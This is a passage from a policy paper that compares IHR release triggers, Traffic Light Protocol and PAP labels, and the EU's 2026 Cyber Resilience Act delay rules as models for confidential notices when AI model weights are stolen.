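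The committee was more worried about related proposals for other articles. Under one, if a state did not accept help within 48 hours, WHO would have had to share the information without considering the state's views. The committee thought this might speed up warnings but damage long-term trust. It also advised against making consultation under Article 8 compulsory, because states might then stop mentioning events they now raise voluntarily.

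Another proposal would have barred WHO from sharing information from notifications with anyone involved in armed conflict. The committee replied that the IHR are meant to apply universally, and that Article 11 does not let WHO exclude particular states.

### How confidential the restricted site is

WHO circulates confidential notices on its Event Information Site, a password-protected website for the national offices that handle IHR business. From January 2013 to February 2014, WHO tracked 273 events and posted 56 of them there, about one in five. The 273 events include rumours, and many presumably turned out to be false alarms or purely local, so the figures do not show how many dangerous outbreaks went unposted.

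The Pan American Health Organization (PAHO, 2021) reported that 177 people in 35 countries of the Americas had access to the site in August 2021. That is about five per country, or roughly 1,000 worldwide if other regions are similar. The IAEA's nuclear theft database has a similar number of readers. A notice that so many people can read may stay out of the newspapers for a few days, but a determined intelligence service could probably obtain it.

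Posting can be quick when the affected state cooperates. *Public health event communication under the International Health Regulations (2005)*, a review of the Western Pacific region, describes how China handled a new bird flu, H7N9, in 2013. A laboratory confirmed the virus on 31 March, China notified WHO on 1 April, and WHO posted the news on the site the same day. WHO had not declared an emergency, so it probably relied on China's agreement to post the news. Over the following years, the median delay between a report and its posting was 1.62 days.

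### Tanzania in 2019 and 2025

On 10 September 2019 WHO learned from unofficial reports that a patient with suspected Ebola had died in Dar es Salaam, Tanzania. It immediately asked the government, under Articles 9 and 10, to verify the reports, according to the WHO statement reproduced in Global & Disaster Medicine's *The WHO is getting nervous about Ebola in Tanzania*. The next day there was another unofficial report, of a positive Ebola test.

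Tanzania formally told WHO on 14 September that it had no Ebola cases, but did not say what had made the patients ill (WHO Africa, *Tanzanian authorities inform WHO they have no cases of Ebola*, 2019). Tanzania was not considering a second round of tests to confirm its results, though WHO routinely recommends this. On 19 September WHO heard that someone who had been in contact with the patient was in hospital, which Tanzania also denied. Two days later WHO made the dispute public in a statement saying it had repeatedly asked for details of the suspected cases without receiving them (CIDRAP, *WHO pushes Tanzania on suspected Ebola cases*).

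WHO's account rested mainly on unofficial reports, so the rule on holding back notified information was not much of an obstacle. WHO still took 11 days to go public, while Ebola was spreading in the neighbouring Democratic Republic of the Congo. It spent much of that time requesting verification. In *Ebola in Tanzania?* (Ravelo and Jerving, 2019), David Fidler, an expert on international law and global health, called WHO's ability to release outside information over a state's objections an "extraordinary authority". He also thought that no country would take Tanzania through the IHR's formal dispute procedure, which would take years. WHO could embarrass Tanzania but could not make the government hand over its test results.

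Tanzania stayed silent but still suffered the kind of harm that governments fear from disclosure. The United States warned travellers about a "probable Ebola" case in Dar es Salaam, and outside experts worried that other countries, not knowing what was happening, might restrict travel. When Ravelo and Jerving wrote their article in October, it was still unclear whether Tanzania had any Ebola cases.

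WHO moved faster in a similar dispute in 2025. On 10 January it received reports from inside Tanzania of a suspected outbreak of Marburg virus, a relative of Ebola. It alerted governments through the restricted site on 13 January and the public the next day, and advised against restrictions on travel and trade (WHO, 2025). Tanzania's health ministry announced that all suspected cases had tested negative. On 20 January, after meeting WHO's Director-General, Tanzania's president confirmed one case, according to SciDev.Net's *Tanzania confirms second Marburg outbreak after WHO chief visit* (2025). If WHO had waited for the government to confirm the outbreak, other states would have heard about it a week later.

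### COVID-19 and the price of consultation

In the first weeks of COVID-19, WHO's main difficulty was getting information, not getting permission to share it. The World's *Panel suggests WHO should have more power to stop pandemics* (2021) describes an Associated Press investigation, which found that WHO praised China in public while its officials complained privately that China was slow to share critical data, including the virus's genetic sequence. Thailand confirmed the first known case outside China on 13 January 2020, so international spread was evident more than two weeks before WHO declared an emergency on 30 January. From then on, Article 11 was not a great barrier to sharing what WHO had, but a release trigger does not help when a state has not supplied the information.

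An independent panel that reviewed the response to COVID-19 wanted WHO to have the power to publish outbreak information immediately, without seeking approval, PreventionWeb reported. Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand who co-led the panel, also called for guaranteed access to investigate outbreaks. Critics of consultation have a reasonable case, because a disease can spread while officials negotiate the wording of a warning. But in January 2020, the power to publish would have helped much less than access to China's laboratories and records.

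Defenders of confidentiality reply that it encourages states to report early. A government that expects WHO to publish everything at once may wait until it is certain of an outbreak, and by then the best chance to contain it may have passed. China's rapid report of H7N9 is consistent with this, though China also had good reason to avoid the kind of criticism it faced over SARS. Tanzania had the same offer of confidentiality in 2019 and still did not share its test results. The review committee wanted to protect informal reports made under Article 8, but it noted that states seldom explicitly use that provision.

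Nobody seems to have measured how many early reports result from confidentiality. Confidentiality probably helps most when a government is willing to cooperate but worried about overreaction, and least when the government wants to hide the event. In the latter case, WHO's power to use unofficial reports is more useful than any promise of confidentiality.

### A shield for trade, with no security exception

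The main fear behind Article 11 is economic harm to the reporting state. When a country reports a dangerous disease, tourists cancel trips and other governments may ban its exports, sometimes with little medical justification. The IHR aim to control disease while avoiding "unnecessary interference with international traffic and trade". WHO holds a notice back at first to give the affected state time to investigate before other countries close their borders.

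The IHR have no clause that lets states withhold information for national security. A state cannot refuse to report an outbreak because it began in a military laboratory, or leave out case numbers because they would show that an army unit is too ill to fight. The clearest limit on disclosure is that the duty covers only "public health information", so an intelligence service that discovered the outbreak by tapping a telephone would not have to reveal how it found out.

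When the United States accepted the IHR in December 2006, it tried to add something close to a security exception. Article 9 requires states to report health risks outside their own territory only as far as practicable. The United States filed an "understanding" that a notification would not be practicable if it would undermine the ability of its armed forces to operate effectively in pursuit of national security interests. This could cover an outbreak among US troops abroad if reporting it would reveal that they were too ill for an operation. The understanding does not mention outbreaks inside the United States, which the country must report under Article 6.

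Iran objected that most WHO members had strongly rejected a similar exclusion during the negotiations. The United States had filed a statement of how it read the text, which is weaker than a formal reservation and does not bind other governments. Still, the episode suggests that states will want a security exception even if a treaty omits one. States negotiating rules on stolen AI weights would probably do better to agree on a narrow exception than to let each military write its own.

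### Applying the triggers to stolen weights

A breach notice could follow the same basic sequence. The state would report the theft in confidence to an international body, which would inform other governments once a release trigger applied. The IHR's four triggers have rough equivalents:

| IHR release trigger | Equivalent for stolen weights | Who could supply the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Declared emergency | The body finds that the stolen model could seriously harm other countries | The developer, or a government institute that has tested the model |
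| Confirmed international spread | A copy has left the victim's country | Investigators, or anyone abroad who recognises the model's output |
| Control measures likely to fail, or a state unable to carry them out | The victim cannot seize or disable every copy | The victim's police and security services |
| Traffic that needs immediate control | The thief is moving files or renting computers through countries that could still intervene | Hosting and cloud companies |

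The emergency trigger could work faster for AI than for disease. Doctors may need weeks to learn how dangerous a new virus is, whereas a developer has usually tested a model's abilities before anyone steals it. Governments could agree in advance on the level of hacking or biological capability that would make any theft an emergency. The body would then need to confirm only which model the thief had taken and whether the copy was complete. However, the evidence about a model's abilities would be harder to check independently. Laboratories in several countries can test samples of a virus, but only the developer and perhaps one government may have tested an unreleased model. Most of the evidence on whether the theft had to be disclosed would therefore come from the state that wanted to keep it quiet.

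International spread is a poor test for stolen weights. An outbreak usually takes time to cross borders, and patients abroad turn up in hospitals. A thief working over the internet may send the weights to another country during the theft, before the victim notices. If the thief then keeps them on a private server, there may be no sign of the copy for months. The test could therefore be met from the start without anyone being able to prove it. It might be better to presume that the copy has gone abroad unless the victim has good evidence that the transfer failed.

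By contrast, the trigger for failed control measures would apply to almost every complete theft, because nobody can prove that the last copy is gone. Read literally, it would end the confidential stage almost as soon as it began. It could still help distinguish complete thefts from partial ones.

The traffic trigger is the most applicable to stolen model weights, at least for the first few hours. If the thief has stored the files with a hosting company in another country, that country's police may be able to freeze the server before the thief moves them. But Article 11 is designed to inform all states, whereas in this case a single government needs the message at once. Telling the other 195 might warn the thief in time to move the files. The equivalent trigger should therefore release information only to a government that can stop the transfer.

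The IHR can include every state because a virus threatens all of them, including rivals of the country where it appeared. When model weights are stolen, one of the states receiving the notice may be the thief, and a body bound by WHO's rule against excluding particular states would have to inform it anyway.

The rules on unofficial reports would also discourage tips about stolen weights. WHO has to approach the country where an outbreak is supposedly happening before it acts on such a report. If an intelligence service told an AI body that stolen weights were on a military server in another country, a similar rule would require the body to ask that country about the weights. Few intelligence services would send such a tip, particularly if the body could keep its source confidential only when it found a good enough reason.

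None of the four triggers depends on whether releasing the information would help someone repeat the event. For outbreaks this usually matters little, because case numbers and symptoms do not help anyone start an epidemic. The genetic sequence of a dangerous virus might, but when states argued about sequences during the IHR negotiations, they were mostly concerned with fair access to vaccines and other products based on them. The method used to steal model weights is much more directly reusable, as long as other developers have the same security flaw.

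Article 11's triggers for sharing information could therefore govern disclosure of the theft itself, the model's identity and its capabilities. Other governments need this information even if nobody has closed the flaw that allowed the theft. Details of the method fit the IHR's sentence about preventing similar incidents, but their release should also depend on whether recipients have a mitigation, as under the EU's 2026 rules on vulnerability notices. Most details of the victim's defences would stay confidential under the test in Article 11(1), because other governments can respond to a theft without knowing how the victim's alarms work.

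## The Traffic Light Protocol: labels that limit onward sharing

The Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) is a set of colour-coded labels that senders use to set how far recipients may share sensitive information. Under the amended nuclear convention, a recipient must ask for consent before sharing a warning, whereas with most TLP labels the sender consents to some sharing in advance. Cybersecurity teams in many countries already use TLP, so it would be an obvious choice for a breach notice. But the labels are not legally binding, and their meaning is less clear when the recipient is a government.

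### Origin and definitions

According to Help Net Security's *FIRST launches Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 with important updates*, a British government body, the National Infrastructure Security Co-ordination Centre, established TLP in 1999. The centre wanted to encourage companies and officials to share security information. Other groups then adapted the labels. Stikvoort (2009) wrote one version, *ISTLP*, for a network of accredited response teams. Under this version, guests had to leave the room before anyone discussed RED information.

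FIRST, the international association of incident response teams, published standard definitions of the labels in 2016 and issued the current version, TLP 2.0, in August 2022. A common standard is useful because organisations have their own, often incompatible, rules for classifying information. Kopriva (2022) points out in *TLP 2.0 is here* that without a common standard, a sender would have to attach its whole rulebook to each warning.

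FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)* defines four labels and a stricter form of one of them:

| Label | Whom a recipient may tell | When a sender may use it |
|---|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Nobody else; at a meeting, only those present have the information | Acting on the information would put the privacy, reputation or operations of the organisations involved at significant risk |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's own organisation who need to know | As for AMBER, if the sender wants the information to stay in that organisation |
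| TLP:AMBER | People in the recipient's organisation and its clients who need to know, to protect themselves and prevent further harm | Recipients need help to act on the information, but wider sharing is risky |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's community, but not through public channels | The information would raise awareness in the wider community |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone | There is little or no foreseeable risk of misuse |

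An "organization" is a group whose members are formally affiliated and follow the organisation's common policies. It can be as broad as all the members of an information-sharing body, "but rarely broader". "Clients" are people or entities that receive cybersecurity services from the organisation. For a team with national responsibility, such as a country's computer security incident response team (CSIRT), clients include the team's stakeholders and constituents, the bodies it serves.

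A "community" is a group with common goals, practices and informal trust relationships, such as all the cybersecurity practitioners in a country. If the sender of a GREEN notice does not define the community, recipients should assume it means cybersecurity practitioners in general. Some of those practitioners may work for the government that stole the weights, so a state should always define the community when it sends a GREEN notice.

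### Marking a notice and asking to share it

A sender puts the label, with any extra restrictions, in the header and footer of every page of a document. In an email or chat message, the label and restrictions go directly before the information, and an email should also have the label in its subject line. One document can carry several labels if the sender marks where the text under each label begins and ends. For example, a state could label the fact of a theft GREEN and a paragraph on the method AMBER+STRICT.

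Mixed labels can cause confusion, however. BSI's *Merkblatt zum sicheren Informationsaustausch mit TLP Version 17-11* (2017), a leaflet from Germany's federal cybersecurity agency about the previous version of TLP, tells recipients who handle differently labelled information together to apply the strictest label to all of it. A reader following that rule would keep the GREEN part of the notice as confidential as the paragraph on the method. Sending two separate documents would avoid the problem.

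Forgetting the label is worse. The *Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 User Guide* (2022) from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, tells participants in a discussion to assume that anything a speaker has not labelled is CLEAR. Hessen3C, the cybersecurity centre of the German state of Hesse, treats all unlabelled information that way, according to its *Verpflichtung auf das Traffic-Light-Protokoll* (2022). An official who described the method by telephone without mentioning a label would therefore be giving listeners permission to publish it.

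Security software can also share labelled files automatically. LSI's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)* (2023), guidance for Bavarian municipalities from the state's information security office, says that security programs may upload files to online virus scanners such as VirusTotal, whose paying customers could then use them. The office tells municipalities to set their systems to recognise the labels and stop labelled files from leaving, while still checking them for viruses.

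A recipient who wants to share information more widely than the label allows needs the sender's explicit permission. CISA describes three ways to get it: ask each time, make a standing agreement that names the further recipients, or ask the sender to add a caveat to the label. One of its sample caveats lets recipients pass the information to any domestic company that provides them with cybersecurity services. Senders can leave out the word "domestic", but CISA reminds them that a service provider may be from another country or government.

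### One agency or the whole state

If a state sends a breach notice to another country's cybersecurity agency, the "organization" under FIRST's definition could be the agency alone or the entire government. Ministries and intelligence services share an affiliation and some policies, but they have separate staff, rules and purposes.

CISA's guide takes the narrower view, barring an agency's cybersecurity staff from passing AMBER+STRICT information outside their "immediate agency" without permission. LSI similarly limits such information to the municipality that receives it. Under plain AMBER, CISA lets an agency share information with clients that need to know it, which can include national security partner agencies and regional governments. An intelligence service outside the agency could therefore legitimately receive the information.

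Suppose a notice to a national cybersecurity agency reports that a thief got in through the remote-management controllers of the servers holding the weights. As CISA reads AMBER, the agency could tell the AI developers it serves and the country's intelligence service if they need to know. Under AMBER+STRICT, it could tell only its own staff who need to know. Those staff could not share the notice. They could still use it to protect developers, perhaps by advising them to disconnect the controllers, though a good engineer would probably guess the reason for the advice.

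CISA tells the agency to relabel copies of AMBER information as AMBER+STRICT before passing them on. Otherwise a developer could give the information to its security contractor, the contractor could give it to other customers, and AMBER information would soon spread as widely as GREEN information.

The need-to-know condition should stop an intelligence service from using the notice to plan its own thefts, since sharing under AMBER is for protection. But the sending state could hardly check how the service used the notice. Recipients must follow any extra restrictions a sender sets, so the state could add a caveat that excludes intelligence and military bodies. It would need to word the caveat carefully. One of BSI's sample caveats restricts AMBER information to state organisations, which would exclude the companies that have to fix the flaw while still allowing intelligence services to receive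 the notice.

An AMBER notice sent to an international body may spread much further than the sender intends. CISA lets the management of a formal sharing group pass AMBER information to the group's members if the sender addressed it to the group. By the same reasoning, the secretariat of a body with 190 member states could circulate an AMBER notice to all of them. According to CISA, an AMBER+STRICT notice would stop at the secretariat, but a member state could use FIRST's broad definition of an organisation to argue that the whole membership was entitled to read it.

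Countries also interpret the labels differently. Under FIRST's definition of RED, an official who received a notice could not brief the minister on it. The French cybersecurity agency's policy (ANSSI, 2022) allows RED information to circulate within a legal entity among people who need to know. CISA requires a company to get permission before giving AMBER information to its outside security provider, while ANSSI lets a recipient share it with a contractor to protect the recipient's own systems.

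ANSSI applies its own interpretation of the labels only to information it produces, and uses FIRST's definitions for what it receives. This rule is sensible, but a foreign official needs to know it before opening a French notice. FIRST makes the sender responsible for ensuring that recipients understand and can follow the labels. States would do best to agree on definitions before a theft, including a list of the agencies that count as one organisation.

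### Limiting what recipients do

A recipient can comply fully with TLP, telling nobody about a notice, and still alert the thief by acting on it. Suppose a notice gives the internet address of a server where the thief is collecting stolen files. A company abroad finds that one of its machines is sending data to that server and blocks the address. The thief sees the transfer stop, suspects that someone has identified the server, and moves the weights before the police can seize the server.

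The Permissible Actions Protocol (PAP) addresses this problem by limiting what recipients may do with information. It appeared in 2016 in MISP, a software platform for sharing information about malicious programs. Kamienski (2022), in *STIX 2.1 PAP marking definition*, describes PAP as indicating how much risk of an attacker noticing the defenders' analysis or actions is acceptable. ANSSI puts a PAP label beside the TLP label on its operational information, and uses these definitions:

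- PAP:RED limits use to isolated systems for detection and investigation. Staff may search copies of logs they have already collected, but may not look anything up on an outside service that could reveal their interest.
- PAP:AMBER allows passive use that the attacker cannot see, such as searching live systems for traces of an intrusion or consulting an online database.
- PAP:GREEN also allows visible but non-intrusive action, such as blocking traffic to the attacker's server.
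- PAP:CLEAR allows any lawful use.

ANSSI's *Frequently asked questions* confirms that recipients may not block an address under PAP:RED or PAP:AMBER. If the notice had been labelled PAP:AMBER, the company in the example could have looked for the infected machine but not blocked the server's address. Even under PAP:GREEN, a government could not break into the server to delete the files, because that would be intrusive.

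These restrictions can harm the recipient. If the data leaving the company's machine were the weights of its own model, PAP:AMBER would require the company to leave the connection open while foreign police prepared their raid. Few companies would do so for long. A state that uses PAP:AMBER should therefore say when the restriction ends and give recipients a number to call if they find that the thief is stealing from them too.

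ANSSI uses only eight of the sixteen combinations of TLP and PAP labels. It suggests RED for both when the attacker must not suspect that anyone has identified them, and TLP:AMBER with PAP:RED when several organisations need protection from such an attacker. It never combines TLP:GREEN with PAP:RED, presumably because a whole community is unlikely to act without the attacker noticing. ANSSI also notes that how an organisation handles information can show an observer what it knows and can do. A recipient's clumsy response could therefore expose its own defences as well as those of the state that sent the notice.

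### What governments have promised

In October 2024 the White House's *Federal Government Use of the Traffic Light Protocol* (2024) publicly committed US federal agencies to following TLP markings on cybersecurity information that an individual, company or other organisation shares voluntarily. The Office of the National Cyber Director explained in an announcement, *Doubling Down on Trusted Partnerships* (2024), that the government needed to be clearer about how it handled information it received with these markings.

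The promise applies only when it does not conflict with "existing law or policy". An exception for law is hard to avoid, but a government can change its policy without asking parliament or the sender. The guidance also does not mention foreign governments. A friendly state might count as an organisation that shares information voluntarily, but breach notices required by a future treaty would not be voluntary.

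European authorities also use the labels widely. In a 2023 working paper with draft legal wording, the Council of the EU called TLP an informal non-disclosure agreement and said almost all CSIRTs used it. A 2026 EU regulation, reproduced on the Norwegian legal site Europalov, treats TLP and PAP as safeguards to consider before delaying a vulnerability notice.

None of these undertakings overrides a law that requires disclosure. FIRST did not intend the labels to affect freedom of information laws in any country. If a journalist requests an AMBER notice, the agency can refuse only under a legal exemption, perhaps one for national security. A law can also require wider sharing within government. CISA's guide cites a 2015 US law that required federal agencies to share certain cyber threat indicators with one another. A sender worried about either kind of law would have to ask about it before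 sending the notice, or leave out the most sensitive details.

### What happens after a breach

FIRST's standard has no penalty for breaking the rules, so each sharing group has to set its own. Under BSI's leaflet, anyone who passes on information improperly will receive only public information in future. LSI applies the same penalty to Bavarian municipalities and can impose it without warning. Hesse asks partners outside the state administration to sign an undertaking to follow the rules.

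Exclusion is a reasonable threat to a town council that depends on its state's warnings. It is less attractive against another state, because developers there may have the same flaw as the victim, and a thief could steal the next model from them. The threat may also fail, since the leaks from Microsoft's vulnerability-sharing programme suggest that even recipients who have accepted strict terms may not keep information secret.

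The German rules contain one useful duty that Article 6 of the nuclear convention lacks. Both BSI and Hessen3C require recipients to tell the originator as soon as they suspect that information has been lost or exposed. If a state learned within hours that its account of a method had leaked, it could at least warn the companies that had not yet fixed the flaw.

### Classification and originator consent

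A government can make its restrictions more binding by classifying the notice under its secrecy laws. Classification generally comes with rules on vetting, storage and transmission, and leaking classified information is a crime in most countries. TLP has no handling or encryption rules of its own, although BSI generally requires recipients to encrypt AMBER and RED information when sending it. The labels therefore limit what a careful recipient shares but do little to stop a hacker who breaks into that recipient's computers.

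A state's secrecy laws do not automatically bind foreign officials, so states also make agreements to protect each other's classified information. NATO's 1997 agreement on the security of information, for example, forbids members to disclose such information outside the alliance without the originator's consent. TLP also requires the sender's permission to share information beyond the label, but it relies on trust, whereas the NATO requirement is a treaty obligation.

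This protection slows a warning down. The engineers who could close the flaw may work for a private company and have no security clearance, and many countries that need the warning will have no agreement with the victim. Clearing people or negotiating an agreement can take months. A TLP notice can reach a developer the same day if the sender trusts the agency that passes it on.

A state can use both TLP and formal classification for the same theft. ANSSI and Hessen3C both make clear that TLP does not replace formal classification, and in Hesse a document marked "NATO Secret" keeps that status whatever TLP label someone adds. The victim could therefore send developers the facts they need under AMBER, through their national agency. It could then explain how an intelligence service discovered the theft in a separate classified document for a few allies.

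## Delaying a notice that would teach the attack: the EU's 2026 rules

Since 11 September 2026, companies that sell software and connected devices in the European Union have had to tell national authorities about security flaws that attackers are already using. The national CSIRT that first receives a notice normally passes it to its counterparts in other EU countries, but may withhold it if sharing would do more harm than good. The rules cover product vulnerabilities, not stolen AI weights, but they are the closest existing model for handling details of the attack method in a breach notice. They address when a restriction should end, which the TLP labels do not specify.

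### How a notice travels

The duty to report comes from the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024, which applies to "products with digital elements", from routers to phone apps. The duty covers vulnerabilities that a malicious actor has exploited in a system without the owner's permission, but not flaws that researchers find in good faith.

A manufacturer reports in three stages. Within 24 hours of learning about the exploitation, it sends an early warning, which need include little more than the fact that the problem exists and the EU countries where the product is available. Within 72 hours, it describes the general nature of the flaw and the exploit, lists any protective measures, and indicates how sensitive it considers the information. The final report, with a proper description of the flaw and anything known about the attacker, is due 14 days after a mitigation becomes available.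 This timetable lets a company withhold much of the detail about how the attack works until users can protect themselves.

Companies file notices on an online platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Each notice goes to the CSIRT of the country where the company makes most of its product security decisions. That CSIRT must forward it "without delay" to CSIRTs in the other countries where the product is available. For software sold online, that probably means every EU country (Ruohonen and Timmers, *Vulnerability Coordination Under the Cyber Resilience Act*, 2024). National market surveillance authorities, which enforce product rules, also receive some of the information (ENISA, *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet*, 2026).

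ENISA's *CRA SRP guidance* explains that other CSIRTs see each stage of a report only after the first CSIRT releases it manually. An understaffed team could therefore delay a notice for days without intending to.

### The test for a delay

The act allows a deliberate delay only in "exceptional circumstances". The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/881* (2026) sets the conditions. The first CSIRT must find that the cybersecurity risks of passing the notice on outweigh the benefits, and that restrictions such as TLP labels cannot contain those risks. If labelling the notice TLP:AMBER+STRICT would be enough, the CSIRT has to label it and send it. At least one of four further conditions must also hold, and each has its own release trigger:

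| Condition for delay | When the first CSIRT must pass the notice on |
|---|---|
| The manufacturer expects an effective mitigation, such as an update or advice to users, within 72 hours | After the 72 hours, if no mitigation has appeared |
| The notice contains enough information to build an exploit | Once an effective mitigation is available |
| Part of the notice is enough for other CSIRTs to arrange protection | The full notice, once an effective mitigation is available |
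| The CSIRT learned of the flaw as an intermediary in a coordinated disclosure, in which a researcher and a company agree when to reveal it | Once delay is no longer strictly necessary and those involved consent |

The CSIRT may share a notice even when it passes the whole test. A delay can cover all or part of the notice and last only as long as "strictly necessary".

For the first two days or so, the CSIRT may have to make this judgement with little help from the manufacturer. In what looks like a drafting mistake, the act directs the CSIRT to consider the manufacturer's sensitivity rating in the early warning, but calls for that rating only in the 72-hour notice.

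Each flaw reported under this system is already in use by an attacker, so secrecy can only keep it from others. The Commission expects few notices to contain enough for somebody with limited skills to build an exploit without further research. Its example of such a notice concerns software whose vulnerable version differs only slightly from earlier, safe versions. Anyone who learns which version is vulnerable can compare it with the previous one and look for the flaw in the few lines that changed. The condition is worded somewhat more broadly than the example and could also cover a notice that only an expert could use.

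The conditions treat slow repairs inconsistently. A manufacturer that promises an update in three days and misses the deadline loses the protection of the first condition while the flaw is still unfixed. If the notice would also help someone build an exploit, the CSIRT could presumably switch to the second condition, which has no deadline, though the regulation doesn't address this. If the manufacturer has gone out of business and nobody can offer a mitigation, the second condition could in theory justify delaying the notice for years, limited only by the words "strictly necessary".

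A mitigation also triggers release of the notice as soon as it is available, although many users may not install it for weeks. Keeping the notice secret protects much less once the update is out, because attackers can compare the updated software with the old version and find the flaw themselves.

The condition for coordinated disclosure gives private parties some of the control that the amended nuclear convention gives to the state that supplied the information. It could also produce a deadlock if the delay is no longer necessary but the researcher still refuses consent, because one half of the rule would then favour release and the other would not.

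### An insecure CSIRT or an insecure platform

Article 4 lets the first CSIRT withhold a notice from a CSIRT that may be unable to keep it confidential. If that CSIRT has suffered a cyberattack, the delay can last until it tells the network of EU CSIRTs that it has restored its security. If its capabilities are inadequate, perhaps because it lacks money or runs outdated software, it has to provide evidence that it has dealt with the problem. The other CSIRTs can receive the notice in the meantime. To withhold a notice under Article 4, the first CSIRT doesn't have to weigh the risks and benefits or meet one of the four conditions in the table.

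Under Article 5, when ENISA announces that an incident has cast doubt on the reporting platform's security, CSIRTs may stop using the platform to pass on notices until ENISA announces that it is safe again. The regulation's preamble is firmer, stating that CSIRTs "should" stop.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy summarised comments on the draft regulation from two industry groups, the Cybersecurity Coalition and the Hacking Policy Council. The coalition noted that Article 5 protects messages between CSIRTs but not the manufacturer's original report. ENISA must tell the CSIRTs and the Commission about a break-in on the platform, but not manufacturers, so a company could file details of an open flaw while attackers are reading the reports. In its FAQ, ENISA has since advised companies to wait for the platform to return after an ordinary outage, and said they can contact their CSIRT directly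 if the matter is urgent. This advice is little help to a company that doesn't know about a break-in.

### What ENISA still receives

ENISA normally receives the full text of a notice when the manufacturer files it, even if the CSIRT then delays passing it on. The CSIRT must immediately tell ENISA why it is delaying the notice and indicate when it will share it. This is a considerable improvement on the nuclear convention, under which a state can leave information out of a warning without anyone knowing.

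ENISA receives less than the full notice in "particularly exceptional circumstances", which the manufacturer can claim by ticking a box in its 72-hour notice. The manufacturer must indicate that, as far as anyone knows, attackers have exploited the flaw only in the country where it is reporting; that sharing would probably reveal information contrary to that country's essential interests; or that sharing would create an imminent high cybersecurity risk. ENISA then learns only that the manufacturer has filed a notice, what the product is, the general nature of the exploit, and that the manufacturer has raised security grounds. If this information suggests a systemic risk to the EU market, ENISA must recommend that the CSIRT release the full notice, but it cannot order the release.

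cyberresilienceact.eu's *ENISA's New Guidance Confirms the Disclosure Delay Is for Vulnerabilities Only* (2026), an independent guide to the act, describes the box as a request because the CSIRT decides whether to accept it. The request still has an immediate effect, because ENISA automatically gets the 72-hour notice only if the manufacturer has not claimed these circumstances, according to the agency's submission guidance. Manufacturers cannot use the box for the act's other kind of report, on severe incidents, and ticking it does not postpone any of their deadlines.

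Ruohonen and Timmers trace these exceptions to the negotiations, when some companies and governments feared that details of flaws would spread unnecessarily across Europe. The negotiators settled the dispute by loosening the duty on CSIRTs. In 2024 the two researchers thought the three grounds were so loose that most cases could qualify in principle. The Commission's later regulation is stricter about delays between CSIRTs, but it did not change the grounds for keeping details from ENISA. If a thief used a new flaw to steal weights from one European laboratory, and nobody knew of another victim, the first ground would apply immediately.

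### A store of unfixed flaws

The idea of reporting flaws before anyone has fixed them was controversial from the start. In June 2023 a group of organisations objected in an open letter, EDRi's *Make vulnerability disclosure in the Cyber Resilience Act more secure, not less* (2023). A second letter followed on 3 October. Senior figures at more than 50 organisations signed it, according to ITPro's *New EU vulnerability disclosure rules deemed an "unnecessary risk"*. The digital rights group EFF, which also signed, counted 56 experts among the signatories, including people from Google, Panasonic and Citizen Lab.

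The October letter, reproduced in full in R Street's *Coalition Letter Urging Reconsideration of the Vulnerability Disclosure Requirements* (2023), warned that dozens of government agencies would gain access to a live database of unfixed flaws. Intelligence services might use the flaws for spying, and hackers might steal them, as had already happened at some of the best protected institutions in the world. The signatories also warned that a skilled person can reconstruct a flaw just from knowing that it exists. They feared that companies would become less willing to hear from researchers if each report led to many notices to governments.

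They wanted the EU to drop the duty or require a report only within 72 hours after a mitigation becomes public. They also asked for a ban on using reported flaws for intelligence, surveillance or attacks. The final act excludes good-faith research, as they had requested, but keeps the 24-hour deadline. Its articles on reporting do not ban the use of reported flaws for intelligence.

The Commission argues that CSIRTs need early notice of threats in their own countries so that they can arrange protection. This is convincing when a CSIRT can act on the information. If attackers are using a flaw in a hospital's remote-access software, a CSIRT can advise other hospitals to switch that software off until an update arrives. Under the letter's proposal, the authorities might learn of the attacks only after the manufacturer had released the update. If no protective step exists, early details are much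 less useful to the recipients, and the balancing test should favour delay.

The delay rules partly address the letter's concern. In the worst cases, only one CSIRT and ENISA may hold the details for a while, rather than every CSIRT in the EU. But a thief who broke into ENISA's platform might still find the delayed notices there, because the delay applies only to sharing between CSIRTs. Even the minimum that ENISA receives in particularly exceptional circumstances includes the product's name and the general nature of the exploit, which may be enough for a skilled attacker if the signatories were right about how little one needs.

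The Commission consulted the CSIRTs and ENISA on three drafts of the delay rules, and the public on one. The public consultation drew 34 replies, more than half from companies and business associations, according to the explanatory memorandum to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) .../... supplementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2025). The Cybersecurity Coalition and the Hacking Policy Council both called for more flexibility than the 72-hour limit allows, because manufacturers often need longer to write and test an update, but the Commission kept the limit. This may matter less than it seems, since a notice detailed enough to build an exploit qualifies for a longer delay. The two groups also wanted a generous reading of how much information is "sufficient" for an exploit.

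Their complaint about disputes is harder to answer. The regulation gives another country's CSIRT no procedure for challenging a delay it thinks is unjustified, and sets no timetable for resolving the disagreement. The CSIRT may not even know that the notice exists.

### The first three months

The platform opened on the day the duty to report took effect. Markovic (2026), in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*, described a fairly basic first version that is only in English and requires companies to type in each notice by hand. A representative may file up to 20 notices before the CSIRT has verified their link to the company. This helps in an emergency, but a CSIRT may have to judge a notice before it knows whether the sender speaks for the manufacturer.

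ENISA updated its answers to common questions on 15 October. They show that the platform sets the deadline for the 72-hour notice at 48 hours after the early warning, instead of 72 hours after the manufacturer learned of the attack. A company that sends its warning two hours after learning of the attack will therefore appear late after 50 hours. ENISA plans to correct this. It has also added instructions for people who file a notice by mistake. Only the CSIRT can cancel such a notice.

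There appear to be no public figures on how many notices CSIRTs have received or delayed, or how many have leaked. ENISA's first report on trends is not due until September 2028. For now, the rules show what EU governments were willing to accept on paper, but not whether fears of the database leaking are justified.

### Applying the test to stolen weights

The thief in the earlier example got in through the remote-management controllers of a laboratory's servers. If the controllers are sold in the EU, their manufacturer would probably have to report the flaw within 24 hours of learning about the theft, even if the laboratory were outside the EU, because the act's definition of exploitation is not limited to systems in the EU. The manufacturer could therefore be legally required to tell European authorities about a method that a government outside the EU wanted to keep secret.

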